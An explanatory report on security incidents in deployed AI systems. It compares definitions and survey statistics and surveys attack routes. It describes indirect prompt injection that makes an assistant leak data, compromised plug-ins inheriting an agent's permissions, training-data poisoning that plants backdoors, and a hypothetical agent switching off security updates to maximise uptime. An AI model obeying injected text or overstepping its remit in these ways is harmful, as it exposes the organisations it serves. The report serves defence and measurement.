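# Security incidents in deployed AI systems: how common they are, how they differ from other breaches, and how they should be reported

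## What counts as a security incident in an AI system?

An AI security incident is roughly an event in which someone compromises an organisation's AI system and harm results. An outsider might coax customer records out of a company's chatbot, or trick an automated purchasing assistant into paying a false invoice. Companies and public bodies have given such systems passwords, internal documents and the power to send emails or move money, so a compromised system can do far more damage than a wrong answer would.

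There is no settled definition of a security incident in an AI system. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, wrote in July 2025 that no widely accepted definition of an AI incident existed and that no authoritative government body had issued one. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) was still quoting that passage the following February. Standards bodies and government agencies have since proposed definitions, but these differ. The differences determine whether a blocked attack, an employee's carelessness or a plain software error is counted in the same statistic as a theft.

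### The parts of a deployed system

Imagine a wholesaler that uses an AI system to deal with its suppliers. The system is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on a great deal of text. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot look up a price or send an email by itself. The application is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input, including the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the employee's question, and handles the model's output.

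The wholesaler wants answers based on its own contracts and price lists, so the application also searches those files and copies the relevant passages into the input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Many systems also keep a memory of earlier work. Plug-ins and interfaces connect the application to email, the accounting software and the web. The system logs in to the accounting software with an account's credentials, much as an employee would, and the account's permissions limit what it can do there.

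If the wholesaler tells the system to "clear this month's invoices" and leaves it to choose the steps and tools, the system is working as an AI agent. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, stress how much this changes the description of an incident. An incident in a simpler AI system may consist of one input and one output, while one involving an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory look-ups, and the fault may lie in any of them.

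An attacker can get in through any of these parts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case similar to the wholesaler's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's permissions, and can rewrite contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the actions run under the agent's trusted identity and the logs look normal. The attacker never touches the model, so a definition limited to attacks on the model would exclude this incident.

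### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists describe what an attack damages in terms of three properties, each with a definition in an international standard, ISO/IEC 27000.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people and processes receive information. The wholesaler's assistant would breach confidentiality if a stranger's email contained hidden text telling it to reply with the price list, and it did so. Text that an AI system reads and wrongly treats as an instruction is called a prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the text is hidden in an email, document or web page, as in this example.

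Integrity means accuracy and completeness. A fraudster could breach it by putting a forged contract in the folder that the assistant searches. When an employee asks where to send a payment, the assistant might then give the fraudster's bank details as the supplier's.

Availability means authorised users can use the system when they need it. In a sponge attack, an attacker feeds the system inputs that use up computing power, memory or paid calls to outside services, until it has no capacity left for anyone else.

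Integrity is hard to apply to AI. Language models produce false statements in normal operation, and under the standard's wording an inaccurate answer is a lapse of integrity. A definition of a security incident therefore needs another criterion to distinguish attacks from errors.

### What the definition covers

The most fully worked definition comes from Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, a group that includes people from Microsoft, IBM and Germany's federal office for information security. They started from the definition of an "AI incident" by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. As *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, sets it out, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these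 harms:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Bieringer and colleagues use the same list of harms but define the cause differently. The event must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to one of those harms.

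This definition is broad. If a competitor steals a company's model, the theft breaches confidentiality and violates intellectual property rights. If an outsider extracts customers' personal records through a chatbot, the harm is the violation of privacy law. As worded, the definition also applies regardless of the method of attack. An intruder who disables a hospital's AI triage tool by attacking the servers it runs on, without any AI-specific technique, has still affected the availability of an AI system.

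The harm condition excludes many events, including failed attacks and researchers' demonstrations that an attack would work. An intruder who reads a chatbot's system prompt and does nothing with it has breached confidentiality, but it is hard to say which of the four harms followed, and embarrassment to the company is not one of them. The condition also creates a practical problem, because an organisation may well discover that somebody got in before it knows what they did, and until it knows, it cannot say whether it has had an incident.

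The definition does not mention an attacker. Taken literally, it would include a harmful mistake that the model made unprompted, since inaccuracy is a loss of integrity. Bieringer and colleagues plainly do not intend this. They call unethical uses of AI fundamentally different from security incidents because no attacker is present, and their reporting form has a field for malicious intent, whose stated purpose is to confirm that the event is an AI security incident. One of their sample answers for that field is "no", for a case in which a user did not know that the system had no training on a certain disease and got a wrong result. In practice, then, the form adds malicious intent as a condition that the definition omits. They also leave AI agents for later work, which Pustozerova and colleagues have begun.

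NIST, the US standards agency, is moving toward a different definition. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation to a NIST workshop in May, borrowed a working definition from an existing government playbook. It covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. An occurrence can count even if it causes no harm. This is closer to how security teams already think about break-ins, and it will produce higher incident counts.

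### Incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has, so it can exist without an incident. The security community catalogues known vulnerabilities under public identifiers called CVE numbers, now including some in AI agents, such as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Vulnerabilities and incidents do not correspond one to one. Suppose an email assistant sold to businesses has a flaw that lets hidden text trigger a reply. If criminals use the flaw against forty customers, there are forty incidents but only one vulnerability. A single incident can also involve several weaknesses. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and an attacker compromises the component. The agent checks permissions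 only at start-up and then relies on the stored answer, so the attacker can use account functions that should need fresh approval each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds. At least three weaknesses contributed to this incident, and fixing any one of them would probably have limited the damage.

Even the figure of forty is debatable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as an unsolved question whether a failure that recurs, or a model that does harm across many separate deployments, should count as one incident or many.

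A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's nearest term, "AI hazard", is somewhat wider because it also covers ongoing circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), a specification from the European telecoms standards body, adopts the OECD's definitions of hazard and incident, and so does not count near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, does include them. Sidhu and colleagues find that most policy definitions, including the EU AI Act's, follow the OECD in requiring that a real party suffered harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines incident reporting in nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as a separate design question.

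### Four things that reports merge

Surveys and news stories use "AI incident" for at least four different things.

The core case is an attack on an organisation's own AI, like the hijacked procurement agent. In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool, for example to write a phishing email or fake a voice, and the victim may not own any AI. A leak through shadow AI happens when staff put company data into AI tools the organisation has not approved or does not know about. There is often no attacker, and the tool may be working as its maker intended. An AI system can also fail without being attacked. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. That would make the system easier to attack.

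Combining different kinds of incident can make a statistic meaningless. According to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'*, the security company Check Point reached that figure using three categories: unauthorised or shadow AI use, AI-generated content in an attack, and sensitive data leaked to or through AI services. Unauthorised use counts even if nothing leaked. Attacks on a company's own AI have no separate category and could only appear in the last one, alongside leaks from employees carelessly pasting data into AI services.

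The distinction between attacks and failures is also the one between security and safety, and people draw it in two ways. The first is by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate adversarial action to security. *When it comes to AI incidents*, another article on the OECD's site, makes much the same distinction with real examples. In its safety example, a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate. In its security example, fraudulent prompts allegedly led a trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. The second way is by who or what needs protecting. Pustozerova and colleagues describe security as protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system.

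The two tests usually agree, but they give different answers for misuse, where someone deliberately uses a working AI system to hurt a third party. Misuse is a security incident if judged by intent but a safety incident if judged by the direction of harm. Raunak and Cihon group misuse with malfunction, separately from attacks on AI. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the same workshop, McGregor (2026) counts misuse as a security incident if the user gets around a hosted model's guardrails, so that it serves a request it is not supposed to serve. McGregor's rule seems more useful for an organisation that runs a chatbot, because a customer who talks the chatbot into writing malware has defeated a control that the organisation put there. Under this rule, though, whether the same behaviour counts depends on what the operator had forbidden.

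### Five invented cases

The last column applies the definition of Bieringer and colleagues, including the attacker question from their form.

| Case | Group | AI security incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A salesman pastes a customer list into a free chatbot from his personal account. | Leak through shadow AI | No. The company lost control of its data, but nobody compromised an AI system. |
| A caller with a cloned voice poses as the finance director, and a clerk transfers €80,000. | AI-enabled attack | No. The company's own AI played no part. |
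| A shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not offer, and the shop has to pay. | AI failure with no attacker | No. The customer asked an honest question. |
| A fraudster shows a bank's automated identity check a computer-generated face and takes out a loan in a stranger's name. | AI-enabled attack, and attack on an organisation's AI | Yes. The check gave a false result, and money went missing. |
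| Hidden text in a supplier's PDF makes a purchasing agent try to email the price list to an outsider. A filter blocks the email. | Attack on an organisation's AI | No, but other definitions say yes. |

The bank's case belongs to two groups because the attacker uses AI to attack an AI system. *When it comes to AI incidents* classifies a similar real fraud in China as an AI security incident. In that case, criminals allegedly used face-swapping to get past facial recognition. Adding a count of AI-enabled attacks to a count of attacks on AI will count such a fraud twice.

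Definitions differ on whether the PDF case is an incident because they differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. The agent followed a stranger's instruction, which compromised its integrity, but the price list never left the company. For Bieringer and colleagues, that is not yet an incident, and the OECD would call it a hazard. Under the working definition that Raunak and Cihon presented, it is an incident because the attack put confidential information in imminent jeopardy. A company whose filter stops fifty such emails a month would therefore count fifty incidents under that working definition and none under the other two.

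## How many organisations have had one, and is the share rising?

IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that 13% of organisations in their 2025 data breach study and 21% in their 2026 study reported a breach of their own AI. All of these organisations had suffered a data breach of some kind, so neither figure is the share of organisations in general, for which nobody has a good estimate.

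In other surveys, the share ranges from 8% to 77%, mostly because the surveyors asked different questions of different groups. Very little of the spread is due to chance.

### IBM's two measurements

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations in 17 industries, all of which had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The Ponemon Institute held 3,470 interviews with people who had first-hand knowledge of the breaches. IBM pays for the study, analyses the data and publishes the results. It defines a data breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk, whether or not anyone misuses them. Ponemon excluded very small and very large breaches, and the largest in the study involved 113,620 records.

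According to the accompanying press release, IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), this was the first edition to cover AI security. Of the 600 organisations, 13% (78) reported breaches of AI models or applications, and another 8% (48) did not know whether they had had one.

The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), gives the share only as "more than 20%". Summaries of the full report by two law firms, Alston Privacy and Baker Donelson (*Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*), put it at 21%, or about 126 organisations.

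Could a rise from 13% to 21% be luck? The usual check is the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from interviewing a sample instead of everybody. For the difference between two shares it is:

√(0.13 × 0.87 / 600 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 602) ≈ 0.022

The share rose by eight percentage points, with a standard error of about two points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly four to twelve points. If the true share had been the same in both years, random sampling would have produced a gap at least this wide about twice in 10,000 attempts.

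That calculation assumes random samples, which Ponemon did not draw. The limitations page of IBM's 2025 report warns readers not to apply margins of error to the data. Ponemon chose whom to approach by judgement, did not test whether the organisations that declined were different, and believes its sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. It also recruits a new set of organisations each year, matching them to the previous set on characteristics such as industry, headcount, location and size of breach. Matching reduces the risk that a change in the mix of industries, for example, will move the result, but it does not control for characteristics Ponemon did not match on, which may include how much AI an organisation uses.

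The standard error is still useful because it rules out the simplest objection, that 600 organisations are too few to show a change of this size.

### Other explanations for the rise

Better detection could explain much of the rise. In the 2025 sample, 13% of organisations reported an incident and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. In the extreme case, where all the unsure organisations had had an incident and the 2026 organisations were sure of their answers, the true share would have been 21% in both years, and better detection would explain the whole rise. If only half of the unsure organisations had had an incident, the 2025 share would have been 17%, and the remaining rise of four points would be less than two standard errors. A sharp fall in the share of organisations that did not know would be good evidence for this explanation, but neither the 2026 press release nor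 IBM's own article on the results, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, gives that share for 2026.

The wording changed too. In 2025 IBM described the 13% as organisations with a "security incident on an AI model or application that resulted in a breach". In 2026 it referred to "a breach targeting AI models or applications", and the article referred to an attack on them. It is not clear whether Ponemon changed the question or IBM changed only the summary. Read literally, the later wording is narrower because it excludes accidents, which would lower the figure.

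Other signs suggest that the category became broader. Baker Donelson describes the 2026 figure as covering the compromise of AI systems, training data or infrastructure. Cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads were one of the two most common causes in 2026, at 27%, but the published list of incident types for 2025 had no such entry. More people will report an AI incident if an interviewer prompts them to count a badly configured cloud server as one. Removing every organisation that named a misconfiguration would lower the 2026 figure from 21% to about 15%. That certainly removes too many, because many of them probably named another cause as well, but it indicates how much a longer list could raise the figure.

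The share can also rise because more organisations are using AI. If half of organisations ran AI in the first year and 80% in the second, and 26% of those running it had an incident each year, the overall share would rise from 13% to 21%, even though the risk to each organisation using AI had not changed. (These adoption figures are invented.) More organisations would be getting hurt, but that would not mean that attackers had become better at attacking AI or that organisations had become worse at protecting it.

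### Shadow AI and AI-enabled attacks

IBM publishes two other shares that are easy to confuse with the 21%.

In 2025 Ponemon asked, "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" Twenty percent said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. Baker Donelson reports that the yes share more than doubled to 43% in 2026. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, also reports 43%, but as a share of security incidents. Baker Donelson's comparison with the 2025 figure suggests it is a share of organisations.

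Uncertainty explains less of this jump. If all the unsure organisations in 2025 had had a shadow AI incident, the share that year would have been 31%, still 12 points below the later figure. But a "no" is weak evidence when the question is about tools that staff use without telling anyone. IBM says organisations often do not look for shadow AI. If many of them started looking in 2025, part of the doubling comes from incidents they would previously have missed.

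Adding the 43% to the 21% could count some organisations twice, because IBM asks about shadow AI and approved AI separately and an organisation can answer yes to both. The share that had either kind in 2026 is therefore between 43% and 64%. Many of the shadow AI cases would also fall outside the definition of an AI security incident that Bieringer and colleagues use, which requires harm. Baker Donelson reports that nearly half of these cases involved data loss or compromise, so more than half did not.

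IBM also reports the share of breaches that involved AI-enabled attacks, but its 2025 and 2026 figures have different bases. IBM gave the 2025 figure as 16% of all breaches, including those that came from human error and IT failures. The 2026 figure, which is in the headline of IBM's press release, is 25% of malicious breaches only. IBM calls this "a 56% increase over last year", based on the rise from 16% to 25%. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that malicious attacks made up 55% of the breaches in the 2026 study, so the 2026 figure is about 14% of all breaches, slightly less than the year before.

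The 16% may also have been a share of malicious breaches, which IBM described loosely in 2025. Or IBM may have compared two different things, in which case AI-enabled attacks did not become more common among the breaches that Ponemon studied. The published wording favours the second reading, although a slip in 2025 would not be very surprising. The 56% is not safe to quote until IBM clarifies this.

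### The AI Index and McKinsey survey

The other survey with two comparable years shows no rise. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics from Stanford University's HAI institute, includes a survey of business leaders that the AI Index team ran with the consultancy McKinsey. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported having had an AI incident. The share answering "no" fell from 89% to 87%, and the share who did not know rose from 3% to 5%.

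The 8% is based on the OECD's definition, so it covers actual harm from AI, whether or not anyone attacked the system. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organisations answered the second round between December 2025 and January 2026. The people who answered for them were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. The survey has no responses from China.

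If the earlier round of McKinsey's survey was about the same size, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so the survey could easily have missed a real rise of two or three points. A rise as steep as IBM's would have been harder to miss, because IBM's share grew by about three fifths, and the same proportional growth would have taken McKinsey's from 8% to 13%. Sampling error alone probably does not explain why the two surveys differ, but their different subjects might. Attacks that end in data breaches could become more common while harm from AI in general, most of which may involve no attacker, stays about where it was.

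Stanford HAI nevertheless writes that organisations reported an increase in the number of incidents. It bases this on the firms that had at least one, among which the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. That group is only 8% of 500 firms, or about 40. The published percentages for 2025 (29% with one or two incidents, 50% with three to five, 13% with six to nine and 8% with ten or more) match 11, 19, 5 and 3 firms out of 38. The 50% is therefore about 19 or 20 companies, and if the group was the same size in 2024, the rise amounts to about eight more companies. The standard error of a 20-point difference between two groups of 40 is nearly 11 points, so chance could plausibly have produced the rise.

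The rest of the distribution does not suggest an increase in incidents either. The share with one or two fell by 13 points, but the share with ten or more also fell, from 11% to 8%. Nobody in 2025 said they did not know the number, compared with 5% in 2024. The average affected firm had about the same number of incidents in both years, 4.1 in 2024 and 4.2 in 2025, if we use the midpoint of each bracket and count "ten or more" as ten.

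### HiddenLayer's yearly report

HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, has also surveyed organisations more than once, but its results are harder to follow over time. *77% of Businesses Have Faced AI Security Breaches* (Cawley, 2024) reports that in the 2024 survey, 77% of businesses said they had had a breach of their AI in the past year.

HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders for its 2026 edition. Its press release does not give the share that had a breach, but reports that 31% did not know whether they had had one in the past 12 months. (The release incorrectly describes this as "over a third".) At most 69% could therefore have answered yes, so HiddenLayer's figure seems to have fallen by at least eight points from 77% in 2024. This is not enough to conclude that breaches of AI became rarer, because the margin of error with 250 respondents is about six points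 either way, and respondents who would have said yes in 2024 may have become more careful about claiming to know. It would still be wrong to cite the 77% as the start of a rising trend.

HiddenLayer does report one clear rise, in the share of organisations that consider shadow AI a definite or probable problem, from 61% in 2025 to 76% in 2026. This fits the doubling of shadow AI incidents that IBM reported, but HiddenLayer's question measures worry. Security leaders may worry more because of events at their own company or because of the news, and the question does not separate the two.

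### Three surveys with higher figures

The largest of the one-off surveys comes from Kroll, a financial and risk consultancy that helps companies respond to cyberattacks. Kroll (2026) reports that 76% of organisations had a security incident "involving AI applications or models" in the past two years. Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers for Kroll in November and December 2025. Their companies had revenues of at least $50 million, and 450 of the respondents were in the United States.

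Kroll's wording is very close to IBM's, but its figure of 76% is more than three times IBM's 21%. The time window explains part of the gap. If the risk was the same in both years and incidents in one year were independent of those in the next, 76% over two years corresponds to 51% in a single year. The yearly figure would be higher if incidents cluster in the same firms, as they probably do. Even if no firm had incidents in both years, the yearly figure would average 38%, still well above IBM's.

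IBM also counts an AI incident only if it led to a data breach, and Kroll has no such condition. A prompt injection that the company caught in time could count for Kroll but not for IBM. Kroll also doesn't specify whose AI was involved, so a respondent whose company received a deepfake call might reasonably report it as an incident involving an AI application. These differences may explain the whole gap between the surveys, but nobody has tested that, and some of the gap could come from the kind of company each survey reached.

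Security maturity does not fully explain the gap between Kroll's and IBM's figures. In Kroll's survey, 89% of organisations with very low security maturity had an AI incident, against 54% of those with very high maturity. IBM's sample may lean towards mature organisations, but even Kroll's most mature group reports more than twice IBM's share. Kroll concludes that sound security prevents AI incidents. This is probably true, especially as better security teams should also notice more incidents. But the survey cannot prove it, because if respondents rated their own maturity, those who had just been through a bad incident may have rated themselves lower.

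Check Point's 54% combines data leaks through AI services with shadow AI use and AI-generated attacks. Help Net Security's *Companies built AI into core systems before figuring out how to govern* confirms that these were the most common types of incident. It also reproduces Check Point's chart with the caption "Confirmed and suspected AI incidents", so some of the 54% may have only suspected an incident. Another 24% could not tell whether they had had one.

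The most recent survey is by Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data. According to Smart Industry's *AI ‘governance gap’ persists across industries as security incidents continue to rise*, Kiteworks questioned more than 450 security, compliance, risk and IT professionals in the second quarter of 2026 about the previous 12 months. Of the respondents, 64% worked at organisations that had deployed AI, and almost two-thirds of that group said their organisation had had an AI-related incident.

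Kiteworks was right to separate out the organisations that use AI, since only they have AI systems to attack. But they made up only 64% of the sample, so although almost two-thirds of them had an incident, that is about 42% of everyone surveyed.

The Kiteworks results also help with a question about IBM's sample. How much difference does it make that Ponemon speaks only to organisations with a breach? In Kiteworks' survey, 74% had at least one general security incident, about 42% had an AI-related one, and 80% had at least one of either type. For those numbers to fit together, about 36% must have had both. So among organisations with a general incident, nearly half also had an AI incident. Among the rest it was a bit less than a quarter. If IBM's organisations are anything like these, IBM's 21% is higher than the share among all organisations would be, and the disagreement with Kroll is wider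 than it first appears. (Some respondents may have reported one AI incident under both headings, which would exaggerate the difference.)

### Comparing the surveys

| Survey | Share with an incident | What counted | Share of whom | Time window | Who answered | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% in 2025, 21% in 2026 | Incident on an AI model or application that led to a data breach | Organisations with a data breach | 12 months | About 3,500 interviews a year, at about 600 organisations | IBM, which sells security software |
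| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | 8% in 2024, 8% in 2025 | Harm from AI of the kinds that the OECD lists, with or without an attacker | All organisations surveyed | None given | About 500 people in AI governance, risk or investment (second round) | The AI Index and McKinsey, a consultancy |
| HiddenLayer | 77% in 2024, at most 69% in 2026 | Breach of the organisation's AI | All organisations surveyed | 12 months | 250 IT and security leaders (2026) | HiddenLayer, which sells AI security |
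| Kroll | 76% | Security incident involving AI applications or models | Companies with revenue of $50 million or more | Two years | 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers | Kroll, a risk consultancy |
| Check Point | 54% | Shadow AI use, AI-generated attack content, or data leaks through AI services | All organisations surveyed | None given | Cybersecurity and IT professionals | Check Point, which sells security products |
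| Kiteworks | Almost two-thirds | AI-related incident | Organisations that have deployed AI | 12 months | More than 450 security, compliance, risk and IT professionals | Kiteworks, which sells data security |

Kroll's survey of 1,000 respondents has a margin of error of less than three percentage points, much smaller than the gaps between the surveys in the second column. Interviewing more people would therefore not make their results agree.

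The results probably depend a good deal on who answers the question. Security staff deal with attacks every day and may count many of them. Someone in charge of AI governance may hear only about the serious ones, or may be inclined to think that the governance is working. The share of respondents who did not know also suggests that their role matters. Only 3% to 5% of McKinsey's respondents could not say whether they had had an incident, compared with 31% of HiddenLayer's. The companies in McKinsey's survey are unlikely to have such a better view of their AI systems. Security staff are probably more aware of how much they are not seeing, although the two surveys also asked different questions.

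Every sponsor in the table except the AI Index, an academic project, sells something to organisations that are worried about AI. Even if all the answers are real, the sponsor chooses what to count and which number goes in the headline, and a broad definition gives a better headline. IBM has the same commercial interest, but its study uses a narrow definition, draws on several interviews per organisation and states its limits frankly.

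### One population, three answers

Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and that in one year the following happens:

- At 60 firms, an attacker compromises the firm's AI system and steals customer data.
- At 20 firms, the AI does real harm by mistake, with no attacker and no data breach.
- At 480 firms, staff use unapproved AI tools or an attacker sends phishing emails that AI wrote, but no harm follows.
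- At the remaining 440 firms, nothing of the sort happens.

Another 240 firms have a data breach unrelated to their own AI. Including the 60 firms with thefts from AI systems, 300 firms have a data breach.

Surveyors could report very different rates for the same 1,000 hypothetical firms, depending on whom they ask and what they count. A surveyor using Ponemon's method would ask only the 300 firms that had a data breach whether it involved an AI model or application. Sixty would say yes, giving a rate of 20%. A surveyor using the OECD's definition would ask all 1,000 firms whether AI had caused harm. The same 60 and another 20 would say yes, giving a rate of 8%. A surveyor using Check Point's categories would ask all 1,000 about shadow AI, AI-generated attacks and leaks through AI. The same 60 and another 480 would say yes, giving a rate of 54%.

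All three surveyors calculated correctly and every firm answered truthfully, but none of the surveyors would report that 6% of firms had an AI security incident as Bieringer and colleagues define it. If the last surveyor asked about two years instead of one, and incidents in the second year were as common as in the first and independent of them, 79% of firms would say yes. That is close to Kroll's figure, although Kroll's respondents may not have understood the question so broadly.

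Ponemon's share can also rise when the number of firms with a compromised AI system stays the same. Suppose that the following year attackers again steal data from AI systems at 60 of these firms, but better email filters cut the ordinary breaches from 240 to 170. Then 230 firms would have had a breach, and Ponemon's share would be 26%, up six points. It is impossible to tell from IBM's study whether something like this contributed to the actual rise, because Ponemon does not interview organisations that had no breach.

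### Is the share rising?

The share is probably rising, at least for incidents that end in a data breach. The other explanations could account for the whole eight-point rise in IBM's figures only if each had close to its largest plausible effect, and wider use of AI would be expected to bring at least some more incidents. How fast the share is rising is much less certain. Several of those explanations could each account for a couple of points, and a true rise of two or three points would fit the evidence about as well as a rise of eight.

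Shadow AI incidents have probably become more common as well. That rise is larger, and organisations that were unsure whether they had had an incident cannot account for all of it, but it depends heavily on how hard organisations looked for incidents.

The evidence that organisations using AI are more likely to have an incident than they were a year ago is weaker. IBM and McKinsey do not publish separate shares for organisations that use AI, and Kiteworks' figure for AI users covers a single year. McKinsey's share stayed at 8%, which does not support a rise, though it includes accidents as well as attacks. A yearly survey of the same organisations that recorded how much AI they used and published the "don't know" answers would settle most of this, and it would not need to be larger than IBM's.

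The figures are also older than the surveys' titles suggest. McKinsey's second round closed in January 2026, and the latest breaches in IBM's 2026 edition date from February. None of these surveys covers the second half of 2026, when organisations were running considerably more capable agents.

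## How do these incidents happen?

In IBM's data, the two most common ways into an organisation's AI are weaknesses in the ordinary software and cloud services around the model. Of the roughly 126 organisations in the 2026 study that had a breach of their own AI, 27% (about 34) had compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and another 27% figure was reported for cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads (IBM, 2026). Some organisations may have reported both causes, so together the two account for between 27% and 54% of the cases.

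*IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) gives a lower figure for these entry points, about one in five affected companies. This is probably a mistake, because one in five is the share of all organisations in the study that had an AI breach.

The results for 2025 were similar. Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) reports that the most common cause was supply chain compromise, in which IBM included apps, interfaces and plug-ins, at 30%. The groups are too small to distinguish 30% from 27%. IBM also found similar incident rates for open-source models and for AI from outside vendors, and concluded that how an organisation manages and secures its AI matters more than whether it built or bought it.

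At least 46% of the affected organisations named neither of the two leading causes, so other routes matter too.

### Interfaces, applications and plug-ins

Programs exchange requests through an interface, usually called an API. The wholesaler's assistant uses one to get a list of unpaid invoices from the accounting software. If the interface doesn't check who sent a request, or which records the sender may see, an attacker can bypass the model and send requests directly. A flaw in the application or a plug-in can also let an attacker bypass the model, by making the flawed component act with the permissions it already has.

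Those permissions determine how bad the incident is. An attacker gains more from taking over a plug-in with access to the whole mailbox than from taking over one that only reads delivery dates. In the worst cases, the system usually lacks both a check on every request and a limit on what each component can reach.

Victims are most likely to notice an attack in their logs, for example when one account suddenly requests thousands of records. But an AI system makes many requests on a normal day, all under its own account, and a patient attacker can hide among them. According to Security Management, 31% of the organisations in IBM's 2025 study that had an incident involving approved AI suffered operational disruption and unauthorised access to sensitive data, and 29% reported a loss of data integrity.

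### Cloud misconfigurations

A misconfiguration is a wrong setting on a rented server, database or storage folder. Suppose the wholesaler copies five years of contracts into a cloud folder so that the assistant can search them, and an employee leaves the folder open to anyone who has the address. A stranger who finds the address can read the contracts without using the assistant. Companies can expose chat logs, training data and access keys in the same way.

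An open folder is worse if strangers can also write to it, because a fraudster could then plant a forged contract like the one in the earlier example.

The missing controls are routine settings that keep new storage private unless somebody deliberately opens it, and an automatic check that reports exceptions. Cloud providers' access logs can show who read the files, but only if the customer turned the logs on and someone checks them. Otherwise the company may first hear about the open folder from an outside researcher or from someone trying to sell the contents.

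### Stolen credentials and model access keys

A company that rents a model from a provider gets an access key, a long string of characters that its application sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the company's expense. Developers sometimes accidentally publish keys in code they share, and malware can copy keys from a laptop.

The damage depends on what the stolen key gives access to. With a key to the bare model, the thief can use computing time at the company's expense, and the company often discovers the theft from the bill. If the provider also stores uploaded files or past conversations under the same key, the thief may be able to read those. An agent's credentials are worth much more because the thief can use them to do everything the agent could do in the email and accounting systems. That misuse doesn't produce an unusual bill, and the login looks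 valid.

Spending caps limit the first kind of loss. Keys that expire quickly and work only from the company's own servers help with both kinds. IBM found that fewer than half of the organisations in its 2026 study were actively securing "non-human identities", its term for the accounts and credentials used by software, including AI agents. It warns that these identities often carry elevated privileges and are hard to inventory.

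### Malicious code in shared models and packages

Few companies build an AI system from scratch. Developers download models, datasets and software packages that other people have published, and attackers can publish malicious ones. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* summarises a 2026 Cisco report on how attackers exploit this. A model file can contain code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. The attacker then has the same access as the computer that loaded it, which in AI development may well include access to training data and cloud credentials.

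Cisco's report describes an attack through a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package imitated an email integration, a component that lets an AI agent send messages. It secretly sent a copy of outgoing messages to an address the attacker controlled.

If the wholesaler had installed that package, its assistant would have kept answering suppliers while the attacker read every offer and payment instruction. The model would not have malfunctioned, and no supplier would have complained about a missing email. The wholesaler could have prevented this by reading the code before installing it, or by allowing the mail component to send only to known addresses. Without either control, it would probably have learned of the theft only when someone else examined the package and published a warning.

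Checking where a model came from is harder. According to Help Net Security, many model repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of a model's origin or of later changes to it. Developers also convert, merge and retrain models in automated pipelines, and subtle tampering can survive these steps.

An attacker can also tamper with a model without malicious code, by poisoning its training data. In research that Cisco cites, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. The model's general performance did not change, so tests on ordinary tasks alone would have missed the backdoor. The experiment does not show that criminals have done this to a company.

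### Indirect prompt injection and EchoLeak

Prompt injection works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish the parts of its input it should obey from the parts it should not. Willison (2025), a software developer, describes three conditions that together make data theft possible in any such system: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. The wholesaler's assistant meets all three once it can search contracts, read incoming email and open web addresses.

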